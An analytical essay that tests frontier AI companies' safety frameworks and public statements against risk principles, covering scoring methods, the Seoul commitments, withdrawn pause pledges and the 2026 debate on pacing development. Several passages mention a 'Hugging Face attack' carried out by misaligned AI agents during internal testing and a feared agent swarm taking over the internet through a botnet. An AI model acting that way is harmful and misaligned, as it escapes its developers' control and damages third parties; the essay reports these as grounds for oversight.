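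Companies have a better argument when they say outsiders lack knowledge. An outsider might demand a test that nobody can run, or miss a danger that any engineer would see. Drafters should therefore ask developers about the technology and invite them to comment on a draft in writing and in public, so others can see what they asked for. But knowing how a model works doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much danger other people should accept.

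*How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, argues that the governance of gain-of-function research was never a technical problem for specialists to solve among themselves. The virologists who had argued most strongly for the research were sidelined when the president issued an executive order on it. Saunders adds the practical worry that if all the talented researchers join AI companies, nobody outside will be able to assess what the companies do.

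The last objection is that general principles do not settle particular cases. ICRPaedia quotes the rule in radiation protection that a decision changing people's exposure "should do more good than harm". The IAEA concedes that ideas of good and harm vary between individuals, so applying this rule takes judgement and is seldom straightforward. Selgelid also doubts that any formula could resolve the hard cases, and wants the public's values to guide decisions about them.

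Principles can still narrow a disagreement. Two people may never agree on whether faster medical research is worth a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, but they can agree that a company has not published its estimate. However, a company can satisfy the wording of an observable test while defeating its purpose. It could publish a risk limit of 50%, for example, and truthfully say that it had set one. Somebody would then have to judge whether the limit was defensible, but critics would have a specific figure to challenge.

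## How to test a stated position against the principles

A company's stated position is anything that it or its leaders have said publicly about what they will do, what they should do or what they believe about risk. A full test compares that position with the relevant principle, the company's other current statements, its earlier statements and its conduct. Comparing it with the principle alone is not enough, because a company can endorse a principle today after rejecting it last year, or while violating it.

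### Passing one comparison and failing another

A company can do well on any one of these comparisons and badly on the rest, as the example of four imaginary developers shows. For this example, we assume that the right limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year.

| Developer | Principle | Other statements | Earlier statements | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a 50% risk and never exceeds it | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
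| Publishes the right limit, while its chief executive tells investors that no risk will delay a release | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes so far |
| Used to accept a 1% risk, but has adopted the right limit and keeps to it | Passes | Passes | Differs | Passes |
| Publishes the right limit, then trains a model that it rates at 1% | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The third developer's position "differs" from its earlier one, but this is not in itself a fault, because the change was an improvement. An assessor should record the direction of a change and whether the company explained it. For example, Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for instance to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced a promise to update its safety cases with a statement that it "may" do so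 if it thinks this necessary. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found no clear justification for these changes. They accept that a company may have learned that its old wording was a mistake, but without a stated reason outsiders can't tell whether it corrected a mistake or weakened its commitment. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pledge to pause, so people can at least argue with its reasons.

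A company's conduct is sometimes easy to check against its promises. xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document describing a model's tests and limitations, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. But a company can't break a promise to stop at some level of danger until one of its models reaches that level, and usually the company itself decides whether one has.

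### Reading a framework sentence by sentence

An assessor should begin by collecting the current documents, including the safety framework, recent risk reports, testimony to legislators and filings for investors. Each needs a date and a saved copy, because a company can replace a web page without telling anyone. The assessor then sorts each relevant sentence by how far it binds the company. Suppose that the subject is outside review:

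| Kind of sentence | Example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | "We will let outsiders test every model before release." | Releasing one untested model |
| Conditional commitment | "We will do so if our main competitors do." | Refusing after the competitors have agreed |
| Goal | "We aim to let outsiders test our models." | Making no attempt |
| Recommendation to others | "Every developer should let outsiders test its models." | Nothing, though a company that ignores its own advice is inconsistent |
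| Prediction | "We expect outside testing to become normal." | Nothing the company does, since only events can prove it wrong |

If a company writes that it "may" do something, the statement is at best a goal, because the company could do nothing and still be consistent with it. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August, xAI had changed this to "we may notify".

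The assessor should also record what a conditional commitment depends on, because a promise that depends on the company's own model is quite different from one that depends on what competitors do.

The next step is to look for exceptions and check who decides when they apply and who can change the text. These details may be many pages away from the promise. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues read, the company committed to halt further development if a model reached a critical threshold. Elsewhere, it made its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", so a reader who saw only the first passage would have thought the commitment was stronger than it was.

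Two people should sort the sentences separately before comparing their results, and should publish how often they agreed. The raw figure can be misleading, because two careless readers will agree on many sentences by luck. Suppose that they agree on 80 sentences out of 100, and that each put 60 sentences in one category and 10 in each of the other four. By chance alone they would have agreed on about 40, since 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

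κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.67

The readers achieved two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is respectable. If each had put 90 of the 100 sentences in one category, chance would have produced at least 81 agreements, and their 80 would have been no better than guessing. They should also list the sentences on which they disagreed, since the company often left these vague.

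Stelling and colleagues used a slightly different procedure, in which one researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores until few disagreements remained. This kind of review catches mistakes, but a reviewer who starts from a colleague's score is likely to stay close to it, so the final agreement doesn't show what two readers would have concluded independently.

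Before publishing, the assessor should send the company the results and the quotations behind them. If the company points to a document the assessor missed, or to an error of fact, the assessor should correct the result. If it merely disagrees, the assessor should print its reply alongside the result. The company may also clarify its text, which would be a good outcome, but the assessor should then test the new text too.

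### When Meta would stop development

Meta once promised in unusually plain terms that if a model reached the "critical" level of risk and Meta could not mitigate that risk, "we will stop development" (Meta, 2025).

Meta no longer makes that 2025 promise in those words. In April 2026 it replaced the document with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which still appears to be current. The new version keeps the sentence but omits the words about stopping. Meta now says only that it will take the measures listed in a table of risk levels.

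The new test appears in two places. In the table, Meta says it will proceed with developing a critical model "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". In a later passage, it says it will continue only if it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to the "moderate or lower" level.

The later passage is a conditional commitment, and the condition is about Meta's own model. Continuing only if the safeguards work means stopping if they do not, so on this reading much of the old promise remains. The table is harder to classify because it looks like a conditional commitment but does not define "acceptable". A second reader could reasonably call it a goal.

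The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level of risk. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer and is responsible for updating the framework. The people who would have to stop a project can therefore decide that it isn't critical, and they have a large say in what "critical" means.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| A model is critical if | It would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Developing it further could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, or releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
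| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Outcomes count only if they are impossible with | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, leaving out general-purpose AI |
| What Meta does | Pauses while it investigates, and resumes only with adequate mitigations | Continues only if the risk is "acceptable" (table) or "moderate or lower" (later passage) |
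| Who decides | Senior leaders, without titles | Two officials, by title |

The change is mixed. Meta removed the word "stop" and the explicit pause during an investigation, which makes the promise less clear. But more models could now count as critical, because a model no longer has to be the only thing that makes a disaster possible. The third row also matters for the argument from competition. Under the old wording, Meta could have disregarded an attack that a rival's model already made possible, since that model was an existing tool. Under the new wording, it can't disregard an attack because another company's general-purpose AI already makes it possible.

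Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Each description is accurate for part of Meta's change.

Meta's two current statements conflict if "acceptable" allows more risk than "moderate or lower", and Meta could settle this with a one-line reply. Neither statement meets the principle that a company should publish a limit on risk, because neither term comes with a probability. Meta's promise about development can be tested against its conduct only when a model becomes critical. Meta also says it will publish a preparedness report, covering risks and safeguards, for each frontier model it releases, and this related promise can already be tested. It announced a report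 for its model Muse Spark on the same day as the new framework.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Many of these frameworks exist because of a government summit held in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and several others signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately mitigated them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

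"Intolerable" in the Seoul text sounds like the highest risk zone in British nuclear regulation, where the regulator sets the boundary and expresses it as a probability. The Seoul text instead lets each company choose its own thresholds, with advice from governments where appropriate, and doesn't require a probability. A company could decide that only a near-certain disaster was intolerable and still meet its commitment.

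Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published a framework and six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline. Mistral and Z.ai therefore broke a promise, unlike DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed. But DeepSeek and Alibaba had no framework either, so they protect the public no better.

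### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI also scored the twelve published frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process.

Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 25% if it covers the subject partially with few details, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A statement that says "we may" scores lower than one that says "we will". Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree.

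Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so low scores partly reflect how young the field is. But a company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything.

Companies could gain the most by copying in governance, where the best existing text would bring a company to 75% and the median was 20%. Banks have long had audits and risk committees that AI companies could imitate. In risk analysis, combining the best existing text would bring a company to only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to analyze AI risks well.

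The largest gaps concern basic matters. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger it had not already listed. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, although the Seoul signatories had promised to do something close to this. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

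The scores are somewhat out of date because they cover Meta's 2025 framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and both companies have since made major changes.

### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks. The July 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and harms that AI already causes. The Future of Life Institute gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, without fixed weights for the indicators. The final grade is an average on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

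| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The grades were lowest for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade in that category, a D+.

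Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, but it missed another C+ by only 0.02 points, and the institute's text lists it as a C+ in one place. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is much too large to result from narrow margins or changes in method like these.

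The overall grade combines catastrophic risk with matters such as privacy and watermarking, so the grades for the relevant areas are a better test of a company against principles for catastrophic risk. Because the evidence ends in early June, no grade takes account of the Hugging Face attack in July.

### How scores mislead, and what would help

A company can have good documents and bad practices. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they could not tell a company that follows its framework from one that ignores it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. These companies may have good ideas, but they may also find it easier to make ambitious promises because their models are less likely to require them to act on those promises. The index uses wider evidence. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but the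 index's reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped somebody from criticising it.

A weak framework is still informative, even when the company's private habits are excellent, because it gives the public nothing to hold the company to and the company could drop those habits at any time. A strong framework needs to be checked against the company's conduct, through outside evaluators, audits and staff who can safely report what they see.

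Scoring also rewards wording. A company can earn marks for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything, or for having an auditor even if the auditor is incompetent. Once the criteria are public, the company can hire someone to write sentences that meet them. An assessor can make this harder by applying the text to real events. For example, a framework should lose marks, however firm its language, if it would not have required anyone to halt the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

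Assessors also bring their own values, and Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. The choice of weights alone can change a ranking. If Stelling and colleagues had given double weight to the two groups of criteria on identifying and analysing risks, OpenAI would have beaten Anthropic by about 32% to 31%. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

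The Future of Life Institute has a more obvious stake. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. A company that thinks a ban would be a mistake can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. The outside experts can reduce this problem by giving the indicator little weight, but their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see whether they did.

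It would help if assessors published their weights and let readers change them, and if people with different views of the industry did the scoring. Agreement between existing assessments is weaker support than it seems, because the institute took its safety-framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI.

The most awkward problem is that candid companies can look worse than silent ones. The index criticises OpenAI for finishing outside testing of a model only after a period of broad internal use, but OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its testing related to its internal use. Other companies may have done the same or worse without saying so. Some reviewers also counted it in favour of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there, which could simply mean that nobody had dared to report it.

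In the index as a whole, however, declining to answer the survey does not seem to improve a company's grade. The five companies that answered took the top five places, perhaps because answering helped them or because more careful companies are more willing to answer.

An assessor can avoid penalising developers for candour by recording "no evidence" separately from "fails", and by never scoring an admission lower than silence on the same subject. If one developer admits that it tested a model too late and another refuses to say when it tested, the second should score no higher than the first on evidence, and lower on candour.

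## The leading AI companies' positions tested

Anthropic's safety framework is a good first test because it separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry. The table compares version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, with the eight principles. It also includes a row on stopping, which is relevant to several of them.

| Subject | Anthropic's position in version 3.4 | Result |
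|---|---|---|
| Authority | Recommends that third parties judge every frontier developer's safety arguments, but for now its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Partly passes |
| A limit | Gives no probability of catastrophe that it would refuse to exceed | Fails |
| Benefit and precaution | Will explain in each risk report whether the benefits justify the risks, but doesn't promise to list safer alternatives | Partly passes |
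| Evidence | Will publish a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Passes for release, fails for internal use |
| Candour | Will disclose that each redaction exists, and will admit it if a model poses a significant absolute risk | Passes on paper |
| Competition | Will match careful rivals if it has strong evidence about them | Partly passes |
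| Payment | Does not mention liability or insurance | Silent |
| Answerability | Names the two officers who approve each report, and gives staff an anonymous way to report breaches inside the company | Partly passes |
| Stopping | Would "strongly consider pausing" where no firmer commitment applies | A goal, not a commitment |

The result on evidence is split because of Anthropic's deadline for publishing risk analyses. Once Anthropic decides that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its staff could use the model for weeks before anyone outside the company saw an argument that this was safe. Such a delay is a problem during internal use because the Hugging Face attack came from models being tested internally.

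Outside review has a similar gap. Anthropic must obtain it only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model just below that threshold needs no outside review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. When a review takes place, the terms are good. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or family or romantic ties to its staff. They see nearly everything and may criticise the company's conduct in public as long as they protect confidential information. That is an improvement on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, none of which promised outside evaluators freedom to publish.

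Much therefore depends on what counts as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. AI progress also crosses the threshold if it doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding standard, because a year's work that would normally produce a ninefold gain in effective computing power would have to produce an 81-fold gain.

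In July, Anthropic added that a steady pace of progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI's help. It explained that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. This reasoning is coherent, but a company in that position would already depend on AI for much of its research and would not yet have a duty to seek outside review.

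The same revision reduced the number of Anthropic staff who must be given the complete risk report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The company says it made the change because it has grown and some of the material is very sensitive. It is still hard to hide a serious omission from 200 readers, so the change does little harm to answerability.

### What Amodei adds to the policy

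Amodei has gone further in his essays than Anthropic has in its policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

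This satisfies the part of the authority principle under which companies should ask for a regulator where none exists. But the power to block would apply to deployment, so it might not stop a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

It is also a change from 2024, when Anthropic helped to remove a proposed state regulator from California's AI bill. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. This change of mind is permitted because he gives a reason and the new position is stricter. But waiting for clear evidence of a catastrophic danger before creating a regulator leaves society without one while the evidence builds up.

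Amodei has also addressed, at least partly, who should pay for harm, which the policy leaves out. In his November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, he opposes weakening liability law and says that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from being sued. He would make companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This negligence standard is weaker than the principle that whoever takes a risk for gain should pay for the harm.

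### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

The hardest test for all the leading companies is publishing a limit on risk. They all scored badly on it in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their frameworks, but neither added a probability.

OpenAI's commitment to stop was firmer than Anthropic's is now. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues read, OpenAI promised to halt at a critical threshold. Meta still sets a condition for continuing with a critical model. Both commitments are conditional, and each company judges whether it has met its own condition. They are still better than a promise to consider pausing, because a critic could point to the condition and argue that the company had not met it.

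OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax a safeguard if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without one. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. The announcement makes this clause better than a silent exception. But like Anthropic's policy, the clause lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

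Google DeepMind does worst on consistency over time, because it weakened its promise to update its safety cases and did not clearly explain why. There is too little evidence to say whether it was correcting a mistake or retreating.

xAI's failure was clearer: it released Grok 4 without a model card, which was plainly inconsistent with what it had said. xAI now belongs to SpaceXAI, a part of SpaceX. The failure still counts after the change of owner, but assessors should give more weight to how SpaceXAI handles its own releases.

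### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. When it rewrote its policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic replaced the one line that could have prevented a release with goals that it publishes and then grades itself on. Anthropic is open about this and says the goals are not hard commitments.

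Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He called the change a renewed commitment to safety, using the familiar argument that a pause by one company would not make the world safer. Even if that argument is sound, it does not show that Anthropic was free to act on it after promising something else.

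Anthropic gave people grounds to treat the pledge as a promise. In its current policy, it says that the earlier version "committed" the company. It also used to hold itself to the policy's exact terms. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Readers could reasonably infer that a company that reported a three-day delay would take its central pledge at least as seriously.

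Some of those readers were choosing where to work, and Amodei says that responsible practices attracted many of Anthropic's recruits. An engineer who turned down another offer because of the pledge lost a real opportunity. The public may also have lost out if legislators felt less need to act because the most safety-minded company had already bound itself.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of promises explains the complaint. Roughly, it holds that if you deliberately lead people to expect that you will do something, knowing that they want to be able to count on it, you must do it unless they release you. Nobody outside Anthropic released the company from its pledge.

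Anthropic answers that it never offered such a firm assurance. It has always called the policy a living document, and it publishes each new version with a list of changes. On this view, people could count on Anthropic to follow the current version and to announce any revision. In February, it announced and explained the revision.

That answers the charge of bad faith well, but a power to revise does not make every revision fair. The rules of a pension scheme usually allow the trustees to amend them, and members accept that the details may change. But members would rightly feel cheated if the trustees abolished the pension a year before it was due.

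The timing gives the critics some support. On February 10, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic judged that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. So Anthropic dropped the pledge when it looked closer than ever to constraining the company. But the same facts fit Karnofsky's account, in which staff felt growing pressure to find that models fell short of thresholds, and both explanations may be true.

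Karnofsky also played down how much depended on the pledge being unbreakable. One purpose of the policy was to give lawmakers tested practices to copy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he hoped voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation if the political will was strong. This only required companies to adopt a practice or endorse it publicly. That is true of practices such as testing for dangerous abilities, but less true of a pledge to pause, which no other company could copy with much confidence once the company that made it had withdrawn it.

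Candour is better than a pledge Anthropic would not have kept, as the remaining defence holds, but the company could also have replaced the open-ended pause with a limited one. For example, it could have promised to stop for three months, publish its evidence and ask governments to act. Its decision in November to delay a frontier model by about six weeks suggests that it could manage a short delay even in a close race. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but every company has that freedom.

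Overall, the removal was a permitted change of mind, because Anthropic changed the text openly, gave its reasons, and by its own account had not already trained or released a model that the old text forbade. The new position is still worse on limits and stopping, and people now have good reason to discount any open-ended promise Anthropic makes to restrain itself in future.

Meta removed the word "stop" two months later. It gave up less than Anthropic did, because it kept a condition for continuing, but it was less open about the change. Meta described the new version as "more rigorous", and a reader who relied on that description would not have known that the word was gone.

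### OpenAI's promise about evaluators

OpenAI's nearest equivalent dates from September 12, 2026. That day, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman called this "a great idea" and said "we will do the same". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his full reply, which ended with a promise of more news soon.

The news came 65 days later, when OpenAI announced limited agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment and looks like a retreat from it, but hopes OpenAI will use the pilot as a step towards something better.

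OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling what it promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encouraged similar steps across the industry. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Keeping the Accord promise does not by itself fulfill that pledge.

OpenAI's conduct so far is inconsistent with Altman's promise. It is too early to say that the company has broken it, because he gave no date and OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. If evaluators in the next phase still cannot move around the company as staff do, OpenAI should either say that Altman promised too much or explain why it has changed its mind.

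Like Anthropic with its promise to pause, OpenAI made a simple, appealing promise that later proved hard to keep. Anthropic publicly withdrew its promise and defended the decision, while OpenAI has not withdrawn Altman's, even though the company's arrangement does not match it.

### The call to pace the frontier

By September 2026, people inside the companies were talking about slowing down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and who hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. More than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief lists the objections that followed, including that the industry was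 asking the government to stop work it could stop itself.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

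He distinguished pacing from halting. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has three steps. First, each company admits embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step is the only one Amodei committed Anthropic to taking alone. It does not slow a company down, although the evaluators can report how fast the company is moving.

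In the essay, Amodei changed his position. In January he had written that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. He also says that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

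He changed his mind because of the faster progress since the summer and the July attack, both of which came after January. This is a good example of a permitted change of mind, because the new position is more cautious, he explains it, and other people can check the events he cites.

Karpf accepts much of the diagnosis but doubts that Amodei should be the one to act on it. Anthropic was leading the AI race at the time, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown on Anthropic's terms could therefore preserve its lead. That is a reason to want somebody else to set the terms, though it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere.

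### Who agreed, and what they promised

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that he expected the shift towards safety to have a cost but thought it was worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he welcomed a federal framework but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

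OpenAI did make some sacrifices. It put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. After Florida asked a court to restrict the company, OpenAI also said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. These steps are consistent with what Altman said. But outsiders don't know when the pause began and ended or which models it covered, so they can't tell how much these steps slowed the company.

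Agreeing on a common pace is harder than stopping briefly. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Altman taking staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how difficult pacing is. Anyone who publishes a risk limit would have to answer the question in the article's subtitle, "How smart is too smart?"

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right". The post contained no commitment that SpaceXAI could break. Musk's agreement would become testable if SpaceXAI named a step it would take, such as admitting evaluators on the terms METR has at Anthropic.

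### The reply from David Sacks

Amodei had also asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety without breaking competition law. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology and was the White House's chief AI adviser until March, rejected this. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop seeking permission to "form a cartel". Sacks also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

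Sacks had a point, since no antitrust law prevents Anthropic or OpenAI from slowing down alone. Altman said much the same about OpenAI's safety work. A company that calls the pace of AI development dangerous has to explain why it doesn't slow down itself.

His advice about acting together was less helpful. He said that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but antitrust law examines agreements between competitors to hold back a product. Even if federal officials approved such an agreement, a state or a private company could sue. Amodei's request for a waiver was therefore reasonable, provided that it covered only safety and pace and that somebody outside the industry watched the talks.

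Liability can't achieve everything Sacks wants from it either. The European Union will apply strict product liability to software from December 9, 2026, which should help people harmed by faulty AI products. But no liability rule can make a company pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so Amodei has the better argument when he asks for regulation as well.

The exchange also matters for the principle on authority, because Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a public body to share the decision and an influential adviser told them to decide for themselves. It would be unfair to blame the companies alone for the lack of a regulator, but they remain responsible for what they do without one.

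### What METR measured in November

On November 5 METR published an analysis that seemed to contradict Amodei's call. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. They used about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

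Judging by the dates, this does not seem to be hypocrisy, though the headline makes it look that way. Amodei published his essay about four weeks into the period METR studied, and METR compared that period with the previous year, so most of the acceleration probably came before the essay. He had also given faster progress as his main reason for concern, so METR's estimate supports what he said about the danger.

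Anthropic also did not break a commitment, since the only one it had made in September was to admit evaluators. It invited METR in, and METR published an awkward finding two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Other companies may have accelerated just as much without any outsider measuring it.

METR's estimate also does not prove that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for highly capable models. That threshold concerns AI abilities in general, not only well-specified tasks. It also compares the current pace with the fastest pace Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Still, a doubling on one measure is close enough to the threshold that Anthropic should publish its own calculation. Anthropic has since told investors that models it expects to build will meet the threshold, which makes the calculation more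 important.

A weaker criticism still holds. If Amodei believed that the pace could become catastrophic within a year, Anthropic's own pace was the part he could change most easily. The company's six-week delay came eleven weeks after the essay. If Anthropic worked at twice last year's speed for 46 weeks and made no progress for the other six, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far as it did last year. Six weeks is also only about 12% of one year, the shorter of the two periods that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk.

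Amodei's explanation is that the larger gains need coordination, the second step of his plan. That is consistent with the essay and with the view that a careful company can slow only a little by itself. So the METR finding does not show inconsistency. There is too little evidence to say whether Anthropic has slowed since, but METR could find out by repeating the measurement in 2027. If pacing has a practical effect, the rate should fall, or at least rise more slowly than it would have without the delays.

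### A pause that depends on China

In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He does want agreements with China, and he ranks them by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, and an even harder one would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that America would lose little of its advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat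 fast". He also wants to keep restricting chip exports to China, and he has welcomed a new hotline through which the two governments can report AI incidents.

These positions are consistent with one another, since a government can limit a rival's supplies while negotiating with it, as America did with the Soviet Union. They are also consistent with the September essay, in which Amodei distinguished pacing from halting.

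But they are not an offer to pause if China does. A verified agreement with China would remove only the first of his three reasons. The benefits would be as great as before, and he would presumably still think that companies could build AI safely. Anthropic has elsewhere said that laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to begin a pause together and verify it, but it has not promised to join one.

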